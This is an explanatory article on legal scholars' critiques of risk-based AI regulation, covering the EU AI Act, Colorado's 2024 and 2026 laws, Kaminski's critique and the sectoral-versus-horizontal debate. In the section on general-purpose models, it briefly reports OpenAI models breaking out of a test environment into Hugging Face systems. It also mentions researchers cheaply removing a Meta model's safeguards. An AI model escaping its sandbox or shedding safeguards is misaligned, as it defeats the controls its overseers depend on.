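# Legal scholars' critiques of risk-based AI regulation for the United States

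## Risk-tiered AI laws in Europe and the United States

A risk-tiered AI law sorts uses of artificial intelligence by how much harm they could do and sets different duties for each level. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The United States has no such federal law, and American legal scholars disagree about whether it should adopt one. They dispute whether "risk" is a good legal description of the harms, whether one law for all AI would suit American institutions and markets, and whether the First Amendment's free speech protections allow the duties such a law imposes. Colorado came closest to trying the European approach with a law it passed in 2024, but replaced that law two years later, before it had taken effect.

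### The EU AI Act

The Act's text, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Nobody has to calculate that figure to find out which rules apply, though. European legislators did the sorting in advance by writing lists of uses, and a system's level depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it. (A provider, in the Act's vocabulary, is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.) The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels:

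| Level | Examples | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; scraping photographs to build face-recognition databases | Ban | February 2025 (December 2026 for apps that make fake nude images of real people) |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or rates borrowers; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Legal to sell, with the heaviest duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
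| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure or labelling | August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters, video games | No duties, only voluntary codes | – |

Some systems are high-risk because they are used in sensitive areas listed in the law, including hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under EU product-safety law.

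A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgment itself, documents it and registers the system. Listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas the list already covers. In doing so, it weighs factors such as whether people can opt out of the outcome and how easily anyone can reverse it.

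Classifying AI systems by use works badly for a model that has no particular use. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and the EU later "scrambled" to fit generative models in, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

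Most of the American argument concerns the high-risk duties. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before the sale, the company must:

- run a risk-management process that identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and leaves only a remainder that it judges acceptable;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination;
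- write technical documentation and instructions for use, including the system's known limitations and its level of accuracy;
- build in automatic logs and some means for a person to override or stop the system;
- complete a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets these requirements, which providers often carry out themselves with the help of technical standards;
- sign a declaration of conformity and register the system.

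The text sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It also limits the risk-management duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Once the software is on the market, the provider must keep monitoring it, correct faults and report serious incidents.

The employer that buys the software is a deployer, the Act's term for anyone who uses a system in their work. It must follow the instructions, give a competent person the authority to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

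Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. The assessment must describe in writing which groups are likely to be harmed and how, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

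### What the United States has instead

The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it covers a technology in every industry, so the makers of exam-scoring and credit-scoring systems owe much the same duties. Sectoral regulation sets separate rules for each field, such as medicine, lending or employment, and each field's own agency usually enforces them. The EU's approach is not purely horizontal. Civil aviation has always been largely exempt from the Act's direct duties, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery to what legislators called "a sectoral approach" because the Act and the machinery rules might overlap.

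The AI Act mostly imposes duties before anyone is harmed. The provider of the hiring software, for example, must document it and assess its risks even if the software never treats an applicant unfairly. Liability is the duty to pay for harm already done, and the injured person usually enforces it by going to court. Most legal systems use both.

The United States relies mainly on sectoral regulation and liability. A bank that turns down a borrower with the help of an algorithm must still notify the borrower under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI in medical devices, and federal privacy statutes cover patient and student records. An employer whose software screens out applicants of one race faces the same anti-discrimination statutes as one who does it by hand. None of these laws contains a general list of AI uses or a common set of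 duties for them, so whether any agency oversees a system depends on where it is used.

### Colorado's two laws

State legislatures have added their own laws. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI statute, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its "high-risk" category covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, home, loan or medical care.

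Developers and deployers of those systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an automated system treats people of different races, sexes or other protected groups. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments. The Colorado law clearly resembled the EU Act but was much narrower. It dealt with discrimination and banned no category of AI, whereas the EU Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights generally.

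Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* reports that businesses objected to the risk-management and impact-assessment duties in Colorado's AI law. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes a broader worry in the technology industry that companies would avoid doing business in the state. Legislators delayed the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 the court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

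Colorado senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Under the new law, an employer that uses applicant-ranking software must tell applicants so before the software materially influences a decision about them. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the employer then rejects someone, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the software's name and the kinds of personal data it used.

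The applicant may correct factual errors in those data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They may also ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to overturn the result, and may not default to the software's output. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

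The new statute keeps the 2024 law's provisions on notice, correction and appeal. It drops the general duty of reasonable care, the requirements for a risk-management programme and impact assessment, and the "high-risk" label.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company will usually get sixty days to fix a violation before any enforcement action if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time, which suggests that it expected few cases.

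The law leaves ordinary discrimination suits in place and adds rules for them. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to each one's responsibility, and a contract cannot make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new framework "narrower and more practical". That is right about the duties, but the definition of the technology is in one way wider. The 2024 law covered AI systems, while the 2026 law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that someone uses in a decision about an individual. A fixed formula that adds up points, with no machine learning, could qualify, although the statute excludes calculators and ordinary spreadsheets.

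The output must also be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Advertising, search and content moderation do not count as consequential decisions.

Colorado's current statute has large exemptions by industry. Its main duties do not apply to FDA-regulated medical devices or, except in employment, to most health-care organizations covered by the federal health-privacy statute. Insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can include the state notice in the one they already send under federal credit law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes these sector-specific protections as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 law. Colorado still has a single statute for automated decisions, but it now defers to sectoral regulation in several of the fields where such decisions matter most.

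The law's duties cover decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. The official bill history gives 14 May 2026 as the effective date, but that date applies only to the attorney general's rule-making powers and a few other provisions.

### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's new ones had begun to apply. The EU's had been due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule.

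The duties will also take effect gradually. A provider that lawfully put a model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes its design.

Congress has not taken up anything like the EU's tiers. Its main bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and are closer to the EU's separate rules for such models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced part of it in the House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A bill from Senator Mark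 Warner, described in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Neither bill would sort hiring or credit-scoring tools by risk.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

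The other federal question is pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the question returned to Congress.

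The June 2026 draft proposed to pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If that description is right, the clause would probably not have pre-empted most of Colorado's law, which mainly governs how employers, lenders and others use automated tools.

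By December, the leading bills no longer included even that much pre-emption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major frontier AI proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

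## Margot Kaminski's critique of treating AI harms as risks

The EU Act and Colorado's repealed 2024 law both classify AI systems by the risk they pose. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that legislators who describe AI harms as risks have already decided much about how to regulate them. Risk regulation tries to measure and reduce possible future harms across a population. Kaminski does not want to abolish it, but she objects that legislators have adopted a light version, mostly without other tools, and have paid little attention to what it leaves out.

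### Harm and risk

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. This account describes the crash as a harm, with a victim, a culprit and a payment.

Federal accident investigators looked at the system. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, even though people monitoring a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which in Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. In this account, the crash is evidence of a risk, and the goal is to prevent another one.

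Kaminski thinks the second account is in many ways more accurate, but it changes the subject. It concerns future harm, while the family's claim concerned something that had already happened. It also treats harm in aggregate, so a death becomes part of a rate, which may be lower than the rate for human drivers. Harms that people can measure get more attention, because risk is usually calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the loss. The second account also assumes that the technology will be used. People avoid dangers but take risks to gain some benefit, so calling pedestrian deaths a risk means accepting self-driving cars and some number of deaths.

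In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) distinguishes a quantified meaning of "risk" from a qualitative one, in which the people affected debate what counts as serious. He prefers the qualitative meaning for AI and accepts that it makes rules less predictable. The choice of meaning decides which harms count and which experts are heard.

### Policy baggage

Kaminski uses the term "policy baggage" for the tools and known problems that risk regulation brings from other fields. She describes five main problems.

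Risk regulation usually aims to repair a technology so that people can use it. A law that requires companies to assess and reduce risks seldom forces them to decide against using a tool, as Amazon did with its experimental recruiting software. In 2015 the company found that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", because it had learned from ten years of mostly male applicants.

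Kaminski acknowledges that risk regulation need not have this problem. The FDA, for example, regulates risk by keeping a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. But Kaminski objects that none of the five AI laws, bills and frameworks she compares includes a true licensing system.

Kaminski argues that risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure. A regulator can count cases of identity theft more easily than losses of dignity or autonomy, and harms it cannot quantify can drop out of the analysis. She cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk.

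Regulators sometimes present policy choices as technical ones. Food regulators, for example, chose a conversion factor of one hundred to apply the results of animal studies of carcinogens to people. The figure looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this practice the "science charade". It keeps the public out of policy decisions by making them look technical, and it can delay action while experts search for a technical answer to a political question.

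An order to correct an AI system does not compensate the people the system has already hurt. Regulation can also take away their legal claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device barred injury suits under state law. Kaminski adds that a lawsuit, unlike a risk assessment, treats the injured person as someone whose grievance deserves an answer.

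Regulators learn from court cases about failures they did not foresee. Without those cases, the rules may go out of date. Regulators can keep the rules current by revising them with companies, but this risks industry capture, in which the companies shape the rules to serve their own interests.

Most of the evidence for these problems comes from older fields such as environmental law and food safety. Of the five AI instruments Kaminski compares, only the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was binding law in 2023. Her argument is therefore a well-supported prediction about AI laws rather than a finding about how they have worked.

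### Which number is the risk?

A policy choice can be mistaken for a measurement, as in the case of a hiring tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The tool picks 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants picked | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
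| Unqualified applicants picked | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| All applicants picked | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Share of those picked who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The provider can truthfully say that the error rates are equal, and a rejected woman's lawyer can just as truthfully reply that women's selection rate is only 0.79 of men's (44 divided by 56). That ratio is below four-fifths, a threshold long used in American employment practice as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

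Equalizing one figure makes another unequal. To pick 56 women while still picking 80% of the qualified ones, the tool would have to accept 24 of the 60 unqualified women, or 40%, which is twice the rate for men. Picking just one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80 and meet the guideline, but it would barely change how the tool treats women.

Kaminski points out that lawyers disagree about what discrimination is. Some think the law should require identical treatment, and others think it should also counteract existing disadvantage. Because of this disagreement, no one can determine by calculation which figure measures the risk of discrimination.

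An employer must also choose how to define "qualified." Kaminski describes a 2019 study, published in *Science*, of software that selected patients for extra medical help by using the cost of their care as a measure of their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because of unequal care, and using cost this way cut the number of Black patients the software identified by more than half. Similarly, if an employer defines "qualified" by whom it hired before, equal error rates may only show that the tool copies old decisions equally well for both sexes.

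In one respect the example counts against Kaminski, because the arithmetic made the conflict easy to see. The choice is hidden when a provider picks one figure and reports only that. A duty to publish several figures would meet part of her objection, though someone would still have to decide which figure was bad enough to stop a sale.

### Four meanings of "impact assessment"

An impact assessment is a written study of the harms a system may cause and the steps taken to reduce them. Kaminski calls it the central tool of AI risk regulation, but argues that legislators who use the term may have quite different things in mind. She identifies at least four models of risk regulation. For the hiring tool, they would lead to very different documents:

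| Model | Origin | What the assessment would be |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | A calculation that weighs the cost of wrong rejections against the savings from automation |
| Public oversight | National Environmental Policy Act | A report published before anyone uses the tool, so that the public can object |
| Regulators' effort allocated by risk | A 2005 British review of inspections, the Hampton report | A file that shows a regulator how the provider has controlled a high-risk product |
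| Companies' internal risk management | Corporate practice | A working document that the company keeps updating and may never show to outsiders |

The EU Act mainly follows the third model. The voluntary AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is based on the fourth. A Washington State bill on government AI systems came closest to the second, because it would have required public comment on each assessment before approval.

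The models conflict. Employees may record fewer problems in a document that the public will read, so publication can weaken internal risk management. But if the document stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the company has reduced the risk or only completed the paperwork. The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 was a compromise under which companies would have kept their full assessments private while the Federal Trade Commission published an annual report and a database of selected information.

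Kaminski doubts that companies will protect the public if no outsider can check what they do, but she does not present environmental law as the solution. An environmental impact statement is written once, before the project starts, and the law does not stop a harmful project if the statement is done properly. Anyone who proposes "impact assessments" for AI therefore still has to say who will read them and what happens if the results are bad.

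### The hiring tool in Europe

Under the EU Act, the hiring tool is a high-risk system, and its provider generally cannot opt out of that tier because scoring applicants involves profiling them. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), contrast this with AI in products that already need an outside safety inspection, where the outside body also checks the AI. Most systems that mainly threaten people's rights get only self-certification, but some biometric systems need an outside check if the provider has not followed published standards.

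The Act does not specify whether the provider should use the equal error rates or the ratio of 0.79. Its duties on data, accuracy and remaining risk are too general to settle this, although the provider must tell the employer how the tool performs on relevant groups. Because the provider certifies its own tool, it makes the first decision about what counts as fair, though a regulator can later demand the documents and order changes.

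#### A product or a bureaucracy

Kaminski and Selbst trace this arrangement to EU product-safety law. They write that the Act treats AI systems like "elevators or children's toys, rather than bureaucratic systems for decision-making". A faulty toy can be recalled, but someone treated unfairly by an employer or a public office usually wants reasons, a chance to respond and a new decision.

Product-safety law also allows some harm before a recall, whereas the test under EU rights law is generally whether anyone has violated a right, however small the measurable damage. The choice of regulator matters too, because the Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, and many of these know more about safety than about discrimination. Governments can choose other regulators, and Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency while some countries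 picked their data protection authorities.

The product model also divides responsibility awkwardly. The provider decides how much human oversight the hiring tool needs, and the employer follows the provider's instructions. But the outcome depends on both the tool and how recruiters use it. For example, a recruiter might overrule the tool only when it recommends a woman, which the provider's tests before the sale would not reveal.

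#### The "legal exoskeleton"

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard shell around a soft interior. The shell consists of binding duties and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue for many violations. The soft interior consists of phrases such as "sufficiently representative", whose practical meaning will come largely from technical standards.

The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Companies need not follow them, but a provider that does is presumed to comply with the Act. Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice. If CEN and CENELEC chose equal error rates as the test for hiring tools, they would settle a dispute about equality that no parliament had voted on. They might instead repeat the Act's vague language and leave each provider to choose the test.

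The Commission can reject inadequate standards and write its own specifications. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that standards of this kind form part of EU law and required the EU to disclose the standards at issue. These checks make the process more public than private standard-setting in the United States. But the Commission is not a human rights body, and Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it would resist weak standards as firmly as a court would.

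#### Cliff effects

Kaminski also criticises the tiers themselves because their sharp boundaries create what she calls cliff effects, where a small change in a system's design or use can greatly change its legal treatment. There is still a good reason to have tiers, since identical duties for all AI would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

The enacted law has such boundaries. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for victims. If police run a similar search on recorded footage, the law classes the system as high-risk but does not ban it. A company therefore has a strong reason to sell the version for recorded footage, even if much of the equipment is the same.

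At the lower edge, providers can opt out if their software plays only a minor part in a human decision. Kaminski and Selbst warn that this encourages companies to add human reviewers, whether or not the reviewers do anything useful. Every legal threshold encourages some of this behaviour, but it is a bigger problem here because nobody checks the provider's own classification before the sale.

### How far the enacted Act answers her

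Kaminski's 2023 article dealt with the Commission's draft, and one of her objections is now out of date. She wrote that the draft gave no individual rights to people affected by AI. European data protection regulators had made the same complaint, and legislators responded.

Article 86 of the enacted Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Article 85 lets them complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 27 added a requirement that some deployers conduct a fundamental rights impact assessment.

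These additions give limited help to a woman rejected by the hiring tool. She can ask the employer for an explanation, which may give her evidence for a discrimination claim. She can also complain to the authority, but it will handle her complaint through its ordinary product-safety procedure. The Article 27 duty would apply if a public hospital had rejected her, but generally not if a private company had.

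She cannot sue the provider or the employer under the AI Act. To seek compensation, she must rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination or data protection law. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made national rules more alike.

The lack of a right to sue also affects how the law develops. Under the GDPR, people can take companies and regulators to national courts, which refer difficult questions to the EU's highest court. Kaminski and Selbst expect fewer rights cases to reach that court under the AI Act. Some cases will still reach it. For example, a Bulgarian court hearing a dispute over automated mobile-phone bills asked the EU court whether Article 86 allows a judge to demand the source code.

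Kaminski's 2023 objections to self-certification and private standards still apply. Her criticism that risk regulation tries to fix AI systems rather than refuse them fits the EU less well, because both the draft and the final Act ban some uses. But those bans are narrow, and none covers ordinary software for ranking applicants. Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, kept explanations and human review but dropped impact assessments.

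### The case for regulating risk

Kaminski accepts much of the case for risk regulation, and the hiring example shows why. A rejected woman knows only about her own rejection. She may not know that the tool exists, let alone that it picked 56 men and 44 women. Even with those figures, she would have to find out whether the software or the employer's use of it was at fault, and pay experts to explain a system whose workings the company may treat as a trade secret. A rule requiring the provider to test the tool before selling it could protect every applicant without any of them having to sue.

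Other AI harms are even harder to sue over. A privacy violation may harm each of a million people only slightly, or expose them to identity theft that has not happened yet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone does not give people standing to sue for damages in federal court. Companies then have little reason to prevent such harms unless a regulator requires them to.

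Kaminski therefore wants to add to risk regulation rather than abolish it. The tools she discusses include licences that allow a system only under set conditions, thresholds at which a company must shut it down, rights to contest a decision, and liability as a backstop. For example, a conditional licence for the hiring tool might lapse if an employer used it for jobs it had not been tested for.

Liability is the hardest of these to add, because the obstacles that make risk regulation attractive would also defeat many lawsuits. Legislators would probably have to give injured people better access to evidence or otherwise make their claims easier to prove. Kaminski calls her article mainly a diagnosis and does not work out such a scheme.

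### Rare, society-wide harms

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a different complaint in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A "black swan" is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that American and European proposals concentrated on immediate harms, such as biased decisions, and neglected rare ones that could damage a whole society.

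He identifies three gaps: general-purpose systems whose failures could spread to the many applications built on them, misuse by criminals and other attackers, and damage to political and social institutions. Drug-discovery software, for instance, can also help someone design chemical weapons. He thinks developers have too little reason to prevent such disasters because they would not bear most of the cost.

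Kolt proposes that regulators anticipate large-scale harms and keep testing new approaches. He also wants them to use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together and that can expand quickly as AI spreads. When regulators compare costs and benefits, he would have them give worst-case outcomes more weight.

The enacted EU Act partly closes these gaps with its rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers must also test these models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Members of Congress are also focusing on frontier models, and so are paying more attention to the kind of harm Kolt describes than to harm from hiring tools.

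Kolt and Kaminski agree that conventional risk analysis tends to leave out what it cannot measure. But Kolt's remedy of giving extra weight to catastrophes would not help the rejected applicant, and Kaminski's objection about disguised policy choices also applies to it. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the extra weight a regulator gives it is a political judgement, even when it appears as a number in a cost-benefit analysis.

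## Whether one law for all AI would suit American institutions and markets

A legislator who accepts the case for regulating risk must still choose between one law for all AI and separate rules for each field. Opponents of a single law for the United States mainly argue that agencies regulate AI best in the fields they know, that the EU AI Act depends on institutions the country lacks, and that American technology companies succeeded because the government largely left them alone.

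### Agencies that know their field

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media make the policy questions harder to understand by calling all of these bills "AI legislation".

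The case for sectoral regulation starts from the variety of AI's uses and harms. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, a social media algorithm can show a teenager posts about suicide, and a hiring tool can discriminate against women. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use examples like these to argue that no regulator could write one set of design standards or performance tests for all AI. Standards and tests are easier to write for narrow uses. For instance, a regulator can test AI-assisted brakes the same way as any other brakes, and a road-safety agency is better placed to do this than a new AI agency.

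But Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation rather than a separate AI law for each field. Under this approach, the law requires each company to write a plan for finding and reducing the risks of its own systems, follow it, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the paperwork. Such a law can cover every industry because it prescribes a procedure and lets each company decide what its plan contains. The EU Act's high-risk duties already work partly this way.

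The variety of AI is therefore a good argument against uniform technical standards but a weaker one against a single law covering all AI. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which similar planning rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. Those results may not carry over to hiring tools, because everyone agrees that food poisoning is bad, but a company planning to reduce "discrimination" must first decide what the word means.

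#### Models that belong to no field

General-purpose models are hard to regulate by sector alone. During an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office, and mentions recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The incident involved no patient, borrower or job applicant, so it did not clearly fall under any agency that oversees medicine, lending or employment.

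In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that the law should regulate AI as a technology, starting with design and training. They say some risks, such as the ability to infer private details from metadata, exist wherever a system operates. One review process would also cost less than a separate law for each risk, and it might catch unforeseen harms. Finally, developers cannot control what others do with a model after its release. In one experiment, researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta language model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then produced step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

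Arbel and his colleagues suggest a licensing system in which companies would need approval before developing a new AI system or applying AI in a new context. That is much stricter than the EU Act, which lets most high-risk providers certify themselves. The EU's tiers also sort AI mainly by use, and Arbel and his colleagues think regulating by use is insufficient. Their argument therefore supports controls on powerful models more than it supports a list of high-risk uses. They would also keep narrower laws, such as those on discrimination and fraud.

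In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful about general tools. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and find that each can miss the harm it is meant to reduce or advance one goal at the expense of another. On biological weapons, they suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better than restricting language models. They support this partly by showing that Wikipedia gave pointers similar to a chatbot's. Models have improved greatly since then, so that comparison is out of date, but it is still worth asking where controls would work best.

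Licensing has practical problems as well. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, says licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take years to establish. It could also burden small developers more than large ones.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that common rules suit predictive AI better than generative AI. Predictive tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability, and evaluators can test them against known outcomes. A generative model may write children's stories, legal documents or computer code. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size, so general rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow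 in substance". The paper recommends regulating uses and their effects instead.

This supports a horizontal law for the decision tools that make up much of the EU's high-risk list, but it is less convincing as a complete answer for general-purpose models. Rules about use can deal with a chatbot that drafts a bad contract, but OpenAI's models caused damage during a test, before any customer was using them.

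### Institutions the United States lacks

Kaminski and Selbst write that the EU Act is "not well-designed to be exported". The Act relies on the EU's product-safety system, including national market surveillance authorities and officially recognised standards bodies. A legislature can copy the Act's risk tiers without these institutions, as Colorado did in 2024. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, cites that law as an example of the European style of regulation. Colorado replaced it before it took effect, so its tiers were never tested in practice.

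European rules can also spread without foreign legislation. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules around the world, which happens partly because companies find it cheaper to make one product that meets European rules than to make several. In *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024), a review of Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that Bradford overstates the effect for digital services. Cohen points out that Apple adopted USB-C connectors worldwide after the EU required them, but that online services are much cheaper to vary by region. Large platforms made the changes required by the EU's Digital Markets Act for European users only. If AI companies do the same, the EU's AI Act will do little for Americans.

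Kaminski and Selbst add that the AI Act gives other governments less reason to copy it than the GDPR did. The GDPR restricts transfers of Europeans' personal data to countries without adequate data protection, which makes a similar law valuable to a country that trades with Europe. The AI Act has no such mechanism and depends instead on technical standards to bring countries' rules closer together. The United States and China have a head start on those standards, so Europe may end up importing theirs.

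Congress could create the missing institutions. A harder question is how much it could let a new agency decide.

#### Who decides what "high risk" means?

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, describes how the Court kept emphasising independent review the next term.

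Suppose Congress imposed duties on "high-risk" AI without defining the term, and an agency decided that it covered tenant-screening software. If a software company sued, the court would interpret "high-risk" itself. It could find the agency's reasoning persuasive but would not have to accept it.

Congress could instead tell the agency to designate high-risk uses by regulation after weighing listed factors. The court would then mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within its powers and adequately explained its decision. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give agencies such discretion, but the law firm McCarter & English notes two constraints. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without a principle to guide the agency. The major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to have clear authority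 from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

Lawyers disagree about how explicitly Congress must delegate power to an agency. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson argues that a statute can still do so implicitly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* replies that courts should defer only if Congress has expressly given the agency discretion or limited judicial review. On the stricter view, a judge would decide what a phrase such as "sufficiently representative" data meant unless the statute assigned that job to the agency.

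New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* recommends that Congress define AI terms and create an AI agency with explicit but somewhat flexible authority. The EU's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can extend only within limits, is fairly close to this approach. An American statute with such a list would be easier to defend in court than one that refers only to "high risk".

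*Loper Bright* also weakens the sectoral alternative. An agency that applies a decades-old statute to AI may have to rely on words that Congress wrote without AI in mind, and judges no longer owe the agency's interpretation any deference. The ruling is a reason to write new, more precise laws, whether for one industry or for all of them.

### American success and light regulation

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. He also told the EU that it was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

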